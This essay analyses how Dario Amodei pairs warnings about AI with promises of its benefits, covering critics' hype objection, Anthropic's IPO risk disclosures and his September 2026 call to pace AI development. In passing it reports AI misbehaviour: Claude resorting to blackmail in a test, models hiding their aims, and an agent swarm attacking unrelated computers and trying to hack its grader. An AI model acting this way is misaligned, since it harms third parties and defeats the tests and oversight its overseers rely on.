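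Mowshowitz thought it was "pretty rich" for the head of a company called Anthropic, who had just quoted *Contact*, to accuse others of sounding religious. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* says the chief executive replaced Silicon Valley's usual talk of disruption with an "existential metaphor", and compares humanity in that metaphor to a teenager with the keys to a supercar.

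The best defence of Amodei's allusions is that they are decoration, though others could defend their own writing the same way. Between the film scene and the reference to the soul, he discusses experiments, costs and objections at length, and concedes that he could be wrong. He also defines doomerism by how people think, and someone who refers to films can still think carefully. Yudkowsky can likewise say that his parables illustrate an argument, which a critic would then have to answer.

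A warning's resemblance to religion is poor evidence against it. An essay from the Social Science Research Council compares predictions of AI catastrophe and utopia with old prophecies in which chaos comes before peace. It concludes that the similarities make the warnings less of a concern for policy and more interesting as a sign of "repressed ancient anxieties". But people have told stories about plagues for thousands of years, and plagues are real. The same reasoning would also justify dismissing Amodei, who wrote one essay about a better world and another about the ordeal that comes before it.

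## The objection that warnings and promises both sell the product

Two of the journalists who reviewed *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 thought it was partly an advertisement for Anthropic. The same suspicion applies to Amodei's hopes. An AI company gains when people believe its product could cure cancer, and it may also gain when they believe it could end civilisation, because both beliefs imply that the product is extremely powerful. If that is right, the warnings and the hopes are both sales pitches, and neither makes the other more credible.

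### What the reviewers put first

Anthropic shared the essay with Axios before publication. Axios' column, *Anthropic's warning to the world*, led with the dangers, quoting Amodei at length on terrorism, job losses and dictatorship, and mentioned his optimism only briefly. To explain why the warning mattered, Axios told readers that Anthropic had built one of the most advanced AI systems in the world and that its new tools were "the talk of Silicon Valley and America's C-suites". A reader who had never heard of Claude could finish the column afraid of AI but also impressed by Claude.

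In Fortune, Kahn put Amodei's proposed remedies first, because Amodei had been issuing most of the warnings for years. Kahn found it more newsworthy that Amodei wanted rich people to help those who lose their jobs, and AI companies to steer customers towards new lines of business instead of layoffs. Amodei also wanted progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies' profits, and told billionaires that if they opposed a good version of these taxes, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob".

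Kahn nevertheless called the essay "as much a novella-length marketing message" as a call to action. He explained that the steps Anthropic takes to prevent catastrophes also make its models more reliable and easier to control, which most businesses want. He also noted that Amodei often cites Claude's "constitution", a document describing how the model should behave, as a defence against several risks. The constitution also helps distinguish Claude from its competitors.

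Quartz described the warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". It called the timing "marketing-grade" because Anthropic had released an update to Claude on the same day. That is weak evidence, since AI companies update their products so often that almost any essay would coincide with an update. Quartz made a better point about what Amodei calls "the trap", the idea that AI is too lucrative for society to restrain. It observed that he is standing in the trap himself, "collecting revenue".

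Both reviewers complained that the essay would help Anthropic whether or not Amodei meant what he wrote. Kahn said he was not calling Amodei insincere, and Quartz allowed that he might mean it.

### The hype objection in four steps

The reviewers did not set out a full argument, but their suspicion suggests one:

1. Amodei's warnings and his promises both assert that AI will soon be immensely powerful.
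2. Anthropic becomes more valuable as more customers and investors believe this.
3. Its chief executive therefore has a reason to make both kinds of claim, whether or not they are true.
4. So neither the warnings nor the promises are evidence of what AI will do.

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel described a related problem in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, which used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product and presents them as dangers. A critic who warns that an app can control people's minds, for example, has accepted the app maker's claim that it works. Vinsel was mainly concerned with academics and journalists, who spread the hype without owning the product. Amodei makes both the promises and the warnings, and he owns billions of dollars' worth of shares in the company that may profit from them.

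The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. Someone can have a reason to say something and still be more likely to say it when it is true. If Amodei would issue a warning regardless of the facts, hearing it should not change anyone's mind. But if he would be three times as likely to issue it when the danger was real, hearing it should triple the odds that the danger is real, raising a probability of 10% to 25%. The objection therefore has to be tested on particular warnings.

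### Which warnings would a promoter avoid?

Amodei's essay contains claims that make the product look powerful, but also claims that cause trouble for the company, which a pure promoter would leave out.

| What Amodei writes | What a promoter would like | What a promoter would dislike |
|---|---|---|
| AI may be more capable than everyone within one or two years | No stronger claim for the product is possible | He will look foolish if he is wrong |
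| AI could disrupt half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years | Employers learn that AI could cut their wage bills | Workers and politicians may turn against AI companies |
| China should not get advanced chips | Chinese competitors fall behind | It angers Nvidia, which designs the chips |
| AI companies could "brainwash" their users and deserve a lot of scrutiny | Very little | It invites regulation of Anthropic |
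| Claude resorted to blackmail in a test | Anthropic looks honest and careful | Customers learn that the product may misbehave |
| Governments should redistribute wealth, perhaps by taxing AI profits | Very little | Anthropic's shareholders could lose money |

Amodei's timetable deserves the most suspicion, since a promoter would want to give one like it whatever the evidence. The passages on taxes and on the dangers of AI companies are harder to explain as advertising. A promoter could also describe only the benefits. As head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang praised AI's power, predicted that it would create jobs, and sold a great many chips without warning customers that AI might kill people. If Amodei only wanted to convince people that AI is powerful, his hopeful 2024 essay would have done so with less risk.

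The warnings create a legal risk for Anthropic. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic's chief executive has published 20,000 words on such harm, so he will find it difficult to say that he didn't know about it.

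Anthropic has also acted on one of the warnings at some risk to its business. It refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Department of War labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". It adds that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. A company that talked about the misuse of AI only to attract customers would probably have given way. The refusal is weaker evidence of whether Amodei believes AI could escape human control, because the dispute was not about that.

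Kahn's observation about business customers shows the limits of this test. Anthropic sells itself as the careful AI company, so it can benefit from some admissions that would hurt a rival, much as a carmaker known for safety can benefit from publishing its crash tests. The blackmail result may have helped its reputation. A company can also call for regulation at little risk when nobody expects the law to pass, and critics such as David Sacks say Anthropic would profit if it did. Some of Amodei's warnings are better evidence than the hype objection implies, but it is hard to say how much better.

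### Sincerity and truth

In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha responds to the charge that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position with "I don't buy it." Ojha believes Amodei is close to the technology and feels obliged to describe what is coming, and admires him for granting his opponents' strongest points and admitting that he could be wrong. Ojha gives the example of employment, where Amodei accepts that an economy has no fixed amount of work and that earlier machines led to new kinds of job. Amodei then argues that AI is different because it improves within months and can do many kinds of mental work at once, which leaves displaced workers with fewer jobs to move into.

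A skilled persuader would also concede points, so Amodei's concessions don't prove that he is sincere. But the argument about jobs doesn't depend on his sincerity, because readers can check whether displaced workers are finding new work. The hype objection applies to claims that people must take on trust, such as Amodei's sense of how soon powerful AI will arrive. It has much less force against an argument that anyone can examine or an experiment that other researchers can repeat. Ojha calls the essay "testimony from someone standing near the machinery", and that testimony is the part of the essay that most needs outside support.

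Amodei's sincerity would not fully answer the objection. Investors give billions of dollars to people who believe that AI will transform the world, and very little to people who expect it to be only moderately useful. The heads of leading AI companies would therefore tend to overestimate AI even if they were all honest. This is a reason to doubt Amodei's promises as well as his warnings.

Even if the hype objection succeeds, it shows only that people should ignore what Amodei says about AI's power. Someone who thought the risk of catastrophe was 10% before reading the essay should still think it is 10% afterwards. The fact that Amodei profits from describing the dangers and the cures does not show that either is imaginary.

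One way to judge Amodei's claims is also to look at his record. Kahn recalls that in early 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing up to 90% of software code within months. By January 2026 this was largely true at Anthropic, but at most other businesses the share was about 20% to 40%. He was right about what the technology could do but too optimistic about how fast others would use it. One would expect that error from someone who works at an AI company.

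Another way to test the objection is to ask people who have no AI model to sell. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute is a non-profit, is far more alarmed than Amodei. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who wrote in October 2026 that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". If Slok is right, the economic gains Amodei promised are late. But a technology can be dangerous in the hands of a terrorist even if businesses fail to profit from it, so a weak payoff is stronger evidence against the promises than against the warnings.

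### Extinction as a risk factor

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's post about extinction, the argument turned to Anthropic's planned stock market listing. The State of AI, a small news site, argued that for five years existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss and had helped set it apart from its rivals. Now the company would have to describe the risk in a document for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), signed by its officers and directors. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and tried drafting the risk-factor section.

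Anthropic's IPO prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), pairs promises with warnings. The company filed it publicly on 26 October, having announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft (Anthropic, 2026). The prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose", meaning the development of advanced AI "for the benefit of humanity", 42 times by the Los Angeles Times' count. Anthropic also tells investors in it that it cannot assure them it will achieve that purpose. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, the company says AI could help cure diseases such as cancer, but could also lead to new bioweapons and develop beyond people's ability "to understand and control" it.

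Anthropic's risk factors take up about 94 pages. The company warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that some of its own people share this concern. Its models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. Some models have become better at hiding their aims, which Anthropic says may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

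Nolan thought Anthropic's risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz had nearly the opposite reaction in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and played down the danger and what it would sacrifice for safety. He thought the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. The two judgements are compatible because Nolan was comparing Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what its own staff say elsewhere.

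The length of the list proves little, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which gives lawyers good reason to include every danger they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies stock listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

The tone is more informative, because if talk of extinction raised the share price, Anthropic had every reason to emphasise it when selling shares. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company instead played extinction down, which suggests that it did not expect the subject to attract investors. That counts against the second step of the hype objection, at least for the most extreme warnings. But Amodei had also left out most of what frightened him when he wrote to reassure the White House in October 2025, so the company seems to describe the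 danger more mildly to audiences whose support it needs.

Milder dangers may still help to sell the shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the prospectus presents Anthropic as the company best placed to deal with AI risk. If Anthropic handles a risk better than its rivals do, that risk is a reason to invest in Anthropic. Yet Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes the company's warning to investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful competitors.

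Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. A normal prospectus exists only to protect people who buy shares, and Chakravorti argues that AI needs a second kind.

### What investors did

Investors read Anthropic's warnings and bought its shares. The company priced them at $83 on 18 November, above its range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). The shares opened the next day at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at about $2 trillion. They closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

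This doesn't show that danger had become a selling point. Investors had a more ordinary reason to buy, since revenue had risen from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic's valuation had fallen from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion by late October, and blames slower growth and falling prices for AI. Hubinger's post and weeks of headlines about extinction came during that period and did not stop the fall.

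Investors can also believe a warning of extinction and ignore it. Mowshowitz, comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, remarked that the company might kill everyone, "but in that case the stock and the bond perform identically". No investment pays out after human extinction, so the risk gives shareholders no financial reason to invest elsewhere. A smaller disaster matters more to the share price because the company would survive to face the lawsuits. Share prices are therefore a poor guide to the risks that worry Amodei most, and a high price is no evidence that investors think he is wrong.

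The listing has made Amodei's financial interest much larger and easier to measure. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of the seven founders planned to sell about $260 million of stock and keep a stake worth more than $18 billion. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would still leave each with over $3.6 billion. Anthropic had also committed to spending about $895 billion by the end of September, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. It will struggle to pay unless AI becomes about as useful as Amodei says.

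On the day of the listing, Amodei again paired hope with warning in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He wrote about his father's death and the medical progress AI could bring, then about misuse, economic disruption and loss of control. He promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Mowshowitz had found a more conditional position in the prospectus, which treats slowing down as something the whole industry must do together and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to make AI that improves itself. Amodei could have written the same message whether he was sincere or only promoting the company. Delaying a profitable model while competitors release theirs would be much harder to dismiss as marketing,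 and Anthropic now has public shareholders who would notice the cost.

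## August 2026: the dispute over whether his message is too negative

In August 2026, as Anthropic prepared for its stock-market listing, the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei, its chief executive, was bad for business. Baker, who runs Atreides Management, said on All-In, a podcast that David Sacks co-hosts, that Amodei's warnings had helped to turn Americans against AI. He thought the warnings made AI harder to sell, whereas people who call them an advertisement think they make it easier.

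*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Baker argued that public hostility to AI increased opposition to new data centres, made business difficult for AI companies and could make the United States lose its lead. He wrote on X that Amodei had "lost the argument" on regulation and should "make an effort to be a more positive advocate for his own industry", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist*.

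Baker also passed on a rumour. Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* quotes him as saying that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's head of communications, Sasha de Marigny, called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic employee, also replied, and Baker thanked him for "setting the record straight" but added that several serious people in Silicon Valley believed some version of the story because it fitted Amodei's public messaging. Their belief is poor evidence that Amodei said it, but it shows how some investors interpret what he says.

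### Amodei's answer

Amodei, who rarely uses social media, answered on 15 August in a two-part post on X. In the first part, he rejected the choice between spreading AI widely without rules and leaving it to a few companies chosen by regulators. He thinks AI tends to concentrate power anyway, because the best models need enormous amounts of computing. He argued that fair institutions can restrain whoever holds that power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do. He added that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and spare smaller ones.

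In the second part, Amodei denied that his message had been "disproportionately negative" and called it "about equally balanced between risks and benefits" (The Indian Express, 2026). He offered his essays as proof and complained that social media clips make him sound gloomy to attract clicks, according to Ma (2026) in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*.

In a passage quoted on the software developer Willison's blog (2026), Amodei accepted that AI is unpopular and considered this a serious problem, but he blamed "a crisis of trust" rather than his own warnings. He wrote that ordinary people have long suspected companies, governments and the technology industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". In his view, the promise that AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and most people thought it deceptive. He wrote that a "glitzy marketing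 campaign" would not help and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises.

Amodei gave no evidence for this diagnosis. Decades-old distrust cannot by itself explain why opinion of AI has worsened recently, as polls suggest it has. Something newer must have contributed, perhaps the warnings, higher power bills or fear for jobs. Baker had no evidence about the cause either. Opinion worsened while Amodei was issuing warnings, but it might have worsened without them. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI* accepted the diagnosis and drew a harsher conclusion, that AI has a crisis of trust "because it can't be trusted".

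Distrust may still explain why people respond differently to Amodei's warnings and his promises. Someone who expects a company to lie for profit will discount its promises more than its admissions that the product is dangerous, and so could hear both but believe only the warnings.

### Sacks and Simo reply

Sacks, by then no longer White House AI adviser, replied on 17 August, mostly about regulation. He pointed out that Amodei himself had not denied Baker's story, although his company had. He argued that governments often regulate because rich industry groups persuade them to write convenient rules. He said an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the American driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues. New models, he said, would wait for approval while Chinese companies carried on.

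Kahn answered that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that China already regulates the labelling of AI-generated content more strictly than the United States does. According to *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), Shortform's summary of that week's All-In episode, Sacks repeated his argument that the proposed rules would favour established companies and could give China the lead.

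A more cheerful message from Amodei might satisfy Baker, but probably not Sacks, who objects to the laws Amodei wants. Amodei had already tried a milder tone in October 2025, when he answered Sacks with a statement that left out most of his fears, but the attacks continued.

Fidji Simo, an adviser to OpenAI, said she disagreed with Amodei on most things but called his remark about cancer "spot on". She was frustrated by people who assume that smarter models will lead directly to cures. She thinks biology lacks the data and infrastructure needed to turn intelligence into treatments, and that this slows progress more than regulation does. Unless that gap is filled, she warned, the world could have a superintelligent AI with an incomplete picture of human biology, and the cures could come years late.

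McCarty made a similar argument about laboratory tools in response to the 2024 essay. That argument matters more now because Amodei has made public trust depend on results. If Simo and McCarty are right, Anthropic cannot produce those results just by building better models.

### From an inspiring vision to a cliché

In 2024 Amodei argued that fear was not enough and that people needed a hopeful vision to bring them together. In January 2026 he still wanted to give them "something inspiring to fight for". By August he thought the most famous promise in that vision no longer inspired anyone much. He had always worried that an AI company praising AI would sound like a propagandist, and he now said most people heard it that way.

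Amodei did not present this as a change of mind. In the same post he defended *Machines of Loving Grace*, saying he wrote it because the industry was not painting "an inspiring enough picture". The two remarks are compatible if a long essay explaining how AI might speed up biology can persuade people whom a slogan cannot. But people who distrust AI companies are unlikely to read 14,000 words by the head of one, so they will mostly hear the slogan.

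The cliché remark also weakens his defence against Baker. If most people find such promises deceptive, even a long hopeful essay does little to offset a frightening one.

His new remedy has a timing problem. Even on his aggressive timetable, the great medical advances would come in the 2030s, but in June 2026 he thought powerful AI might be only a year or two away. Governments would have to decide how to control it before any cure had earned him their voters' trust. Smaller achievements could come sooner, and Amodei mentioned "early glimmers" of results in biology and medicine. He said that until there were real accomplishments, he would avoid empty promises and be honest about the risks. If he kept strictly to that, he would have little to offer the public except warnings, which was Baker's complaint.

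A cancer cure would not show that the warnings are right, either. It would show that AI is powerful and that at least one promise was sincere, but not whether the next model will obey its developers. It might also make people less willing to slow AI down, because they would have seen what they stood to lose.

### *Policy on the AI Exponential*

Amodei had explained the public's worry differently in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He rejected the view that AI needs "better marketing" and wrote that people worry about AI because they "correctly perceive that its risks are real". He called their concern "democratic accountability working as it should". He also denied that he was trying to be a "prophet of doom" about jobs.

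The June and August explanations may both be true, because people can see a real danger and also distrust the companies responsible for it. However, the danger and the distrust need different remedies. Curing cancer might reduce distrust, but it would not make the next model any safer, so people who had judged the risks correctly would still have reason to worry.

The essay compares legislators to Treebeard, the wise and very slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. It proposes policies in five areas: public safety, the economy, scientific innovation, civil liberties and cooperation among democracies. Amodei had previously favoured laws that make companies disclose their safety procedures. He now wanted binding rules, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had convinced him that the most advanced models were already a danger to cybersecurity.

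Amodei would base the new rules on how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates American aircraft. Independent testers would examine the largest AI models for four dangers: cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. He added that tougher measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

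The part on scientific innovation makes the pairing more practical. Amodei worries that governments will regulate AI too little and the things it helps to invent too much. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get American or European approval, and he expects AI to produce far more candidates than regulators can handle. He wants them to decide now what evidence they would need before letting AI predictions replace some animal tests, or accepting comparison groups that require fewer patients.

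This partly answers a question his 2024 essay left open, which is how to be careful with AI without making patients wait. If reforms cut two years from the approval process, a drug designed by an AI that arrived two years late could still reach patients on the original schedule. An accelerationist would reply that patients would do better still with the reforms and no delay.

### Is the message "about equally balanced"?

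Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, reports that Amodei counted one major essay on AI's risks and one on its benefits. He is right that there is one of each, but the word counts are less even. *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024), a post on the forum MetaFilter, puts the hopeful essay at 14,000 words, and Kahn put the one on risks at 20,000. The June essay is roughly 5,700 words, estimated from its character count.

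| Essay | Words | Main subject | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | 14,000 | Benefits | 35% |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | 20,000 | Risks and defences against them | 50% |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026 | About 5,700 | Policy, mostly in response to risks | 14% |

In the two longest essays combined, 41% of the words are about benefits and 59% are about risks. About 700 words of the June essay are about speeding up AI's benefits, and most of the rest deals with dangers and what to do about them. Adding the June essay on that basis brings the total to about 37% for benefits and 63% for risks. The hopeful share would reach half only if the whole June essay, including its passage on automated drone armies, were counted as hopeful.

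This is a crude measure, since the hopeful essay also discusses dictatorship and the June essay discusses the prospect of rapid growth. It also leaves out two shorter essays from 2025, one on limiting chip exports to China and one on research into how AI models work internally. Both were mainly about dangers, so including them would shift the balance further toward warnings.

"About equally balanced" therefore overstates how balanced the essays are, although Amodei has clearly written far more about AI's benefits than most people who warn about it. The hopeful essay came first, and none of those that followed over the next 22 months was mainly about benefits, so someone who began reading him in 2025 would have good reason to think of him primarily as someone who warns about AI.

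Amodei did not need to claim an equal balance between risks and benefits. If talking about risks does more good than talking about benefits, as he argued in 2024, he should write more about risks, and he could have told Baker that.

### How the hopeful half gets lost

Even a balanced set of essays could leave the public with an unbalanced impression, because most people know them only through news reports and clips. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) took its headline from one proposal in one of the June essay's five areas. That was a reasonable choice, because it is surprising for the head of a company to say the government should have the power to ban his products, and few readers would click on a headline about comparison groups in drug trials.

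Journalists' choice of what to report can make Amodei's message seem more negative than his writing is. In a made-up example, if half of what he writes is hopeful and journalists are three times as likely to report an alarming passage as a hopeful one, three-quarters of what reaches the public will be alarming. If 63% of his writing is about risks, as in the word count, that share rises to about 84%.

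Journalists sometimes choose the hopeful part. When Financial Express retold the 2024 essay, it led with the prediction that people might live to 150. But journalists favour whatever is new or startling, which makes the cliché problem worse. A possible cure for cancer was news when Amodei first described it in detail, but by 2026 readers had heard it many times, while he kept having new dangers from AI models to report.

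Amodei can't blame only the people who make clips, because he intended both his May 2025 interview about jobs and his January 2026 essay to alarm people. He has some control over what he emphasises, and Ma notes that he had already toned down his warning about jobs and now described AI as multiplying what workers produce.

### The comparison with airlines

Gioino thinks Amodei's mistake is that he keeps mentioning safety. Airlines learned long ago to keep the word out of their advertisements, because it makes people think of crashes. She cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work.

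Her cautionary example is Pan Am, which advertised its security in the 1980s amid threats of hijackings and bombings. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. According to Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, the industry finally stopped using the word "safe" because of the disaster.

Gioino sees the same problem in an Anthropic television advertisement called "There's hope in hard questions". It showed a burning house, facial recognition software scanning a crowd, a person sleeping on a city street and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether people can trust AI. Sam Altman said he thought it was satire. The advertisement also paired hope with danger, but the hope was mostly in the title. Gioino thinks ordinary viewers remembered the pictures and concluded that every AI company, including Anthropic, was bringing about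 a dystopia.

She concedes that talk of safety appeals to engineers, business customers and investors, who take it as a sign of care. The hype objection and Baker's complaint may both be partly right, because the warnings could help Anthropic win cautious customers while making AI as a whole less popular.

The comparison with Pan Am is plausible as advice on selling AI to the public, but it works less well as advice on what Amodei should tell people. Pan Am promised passengers that they were safe, and Lockerbie made that promise look false. Amodei tells people that they may not be safe, so an AI disaster would make his warnings look right.

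Airlines can also keep quiet about crashes because regulators inspect their aircraft whether or not passengers think about the risk. Amodei wants a similar regulator for AI, and he needs voters and politicians to think about the danger long enough to create one. If he kept quiet before then, he would give up the public pressure that might lead to inspections.

### Did the warnings backfire in June 2026?

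On one account, the warnings had already backfired on Anthropic in June 2026, when they led to the suspension of its newest model, Fable 5. Kahn describes the suspension more narrowly, as a temporary move by the Trump administration to restrict foreign access to the model. A government decision of this kind does not show that frightened customers were boycotting Anthropic or that Americans had turned against AI.

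Kahn gives no reason for the decision. Officials may have taken Anthropic's warnings seriously and concluded that foreigners should not have such a powerful tool. But they could have concluded the same from what the company's models could do. The Indian Express traces the administration's improvised interventions in AI to the unveiling of Claude Mythos in April, and a model that can find ways into important computer systems would worry a government even if its maker described it optimistically. Blaming the warnings would require evidence that officials relied on them and would otherwise have left Fable 5 alone.

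Amodei was also asking for government intervention that month, but he wanted any power to block a model to depend on independent tests for four named dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism. He also wanted democracies to share AI's benefits with one another. The restriction on Fable 5 instead helped prompt the British government, an obvious partner in such an arrangement, to study what it would lose if America cut off its access to the best models.

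## September 2026: a call to slow down that opens with the benefits

Amodei (2026) opened *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, by writing that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Four weeks earlier, he had said that the promise to cure cancer had become a cliché. He then asked AI companies to slow down. His earlier essays had asked mainly for disclosure, testing and chip controls, which left American companies free to improve their models as fast as they could. The new request might delay the cures, so it tests whether pairing warnings with benefits can persuade people to accept a delay in those benefits.

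### From the cures to the request

Amodei opens by promising cures, faster economic growth, abundance and a revival of democracy. He again mentions his father's death and adds that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. In the next paragraph he lists the risks, including loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. He then describes Anthropic's search for a "middle way" between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly. He asks for a slowdown in the fourth paragraph, in bold type, with the reassurance that "progress will still seem fast".

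In 2025 Amodei told his father's story in anger at people who said he wanted to slow AI down, and now he uses it to introduce a request to slow down. The story still suggests that he would not ask for a delay lightly, but it also shows that people can die when progress is delayed. His father died only a few years before the cure, and Amodei now hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work. His own cancer is a safer example because it shows what fifty years of medical progress can do and little about how much one more year matters.

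Amodei could have defended the delay with arithmetic. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Even if powerful AI could prevent every one of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of less than 1% of the people now alive. If that year lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, the delay would save more lives on average than it lost. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. If he is right, and the risk includes extinction, the delay is easy to justify.

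Anthropic's chief executive makes a coordinated slowdown sound almost painless. He writes that it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That should attract supporters, but those who agree on these terms have not committed to giving anything up.

### What changed his mind

Amodei gives two reasons for the new request. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because companies increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He fears this process could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

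His other reason is an attack that July on Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software grading them. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, they also sacrificed copies of themselves to help the group succeed. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

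The attack is stronger evidence than the earlier blackmail test because these agents broke into real systems. It supports his claim that misaligned agents can work together to do harm, but it is much weaker evidence about how soon they could take over the internet.

He proposes three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts the sort of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
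- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian states, above all China. The New Indian Express describes four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Although evaluators do not slow AI development by themselves, Amodei wants them first because companies are more likely to keep a promise, and to trust a rival's, if outsiders can check it. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports, so that America can slow down without losing its lead.

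### Why a slowdown had seemed impossible

In January 2026 Amodei had called a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" because rivals would carry on. The French journal Le Grand Continent described the September essay as a reversal, though Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, considered Anthropic's own commitments modest.

Neither of Amodei's two reasons addresses his January objection, because they make AI look more dangerous without making a rival more willing to stop. He partly avoids the objection by asking for less than a halt and by trying to hold China back. He had said in 2025 that he would ask for a slowdown if control methods fell far behind.

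Other people had meanwhile made a slowdown look less hopeless. In August, *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, reported that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies had signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said the same day that companies might have to pace AI development. Amodei was therefore joining a campaign that already had a slogan and his company's support.

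He still thinks a pause would have made "little sense" in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. He writes that trying to solve their alignment problems felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but the 2023 letter did say how to use the time. It asked AI laboratories to develop shared safety protocols, audited by independent experts, and to work with governments on new regulators. Those proposals resemble Amodei's first two steps, and nobody needed a dangerous model to start work on them. He now lists time for public deliberation as one advantage of slowing down.

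### Did his moderation help, or did it waste time?

The best case for moderation is that people learned something new from Amodei's call to slow down, because he had resisted the idea and could name the events that changed his mind. Another call from someone who had demanded a halt every year since 2023 would have surprised nobody. Amodei also ran one of the leading companies, because he had kept building AI while others asked him to stop. Unlike a campaigner outside the industry, he could therefore offer a concrete commitment, which OpenAI promised to match the same day.

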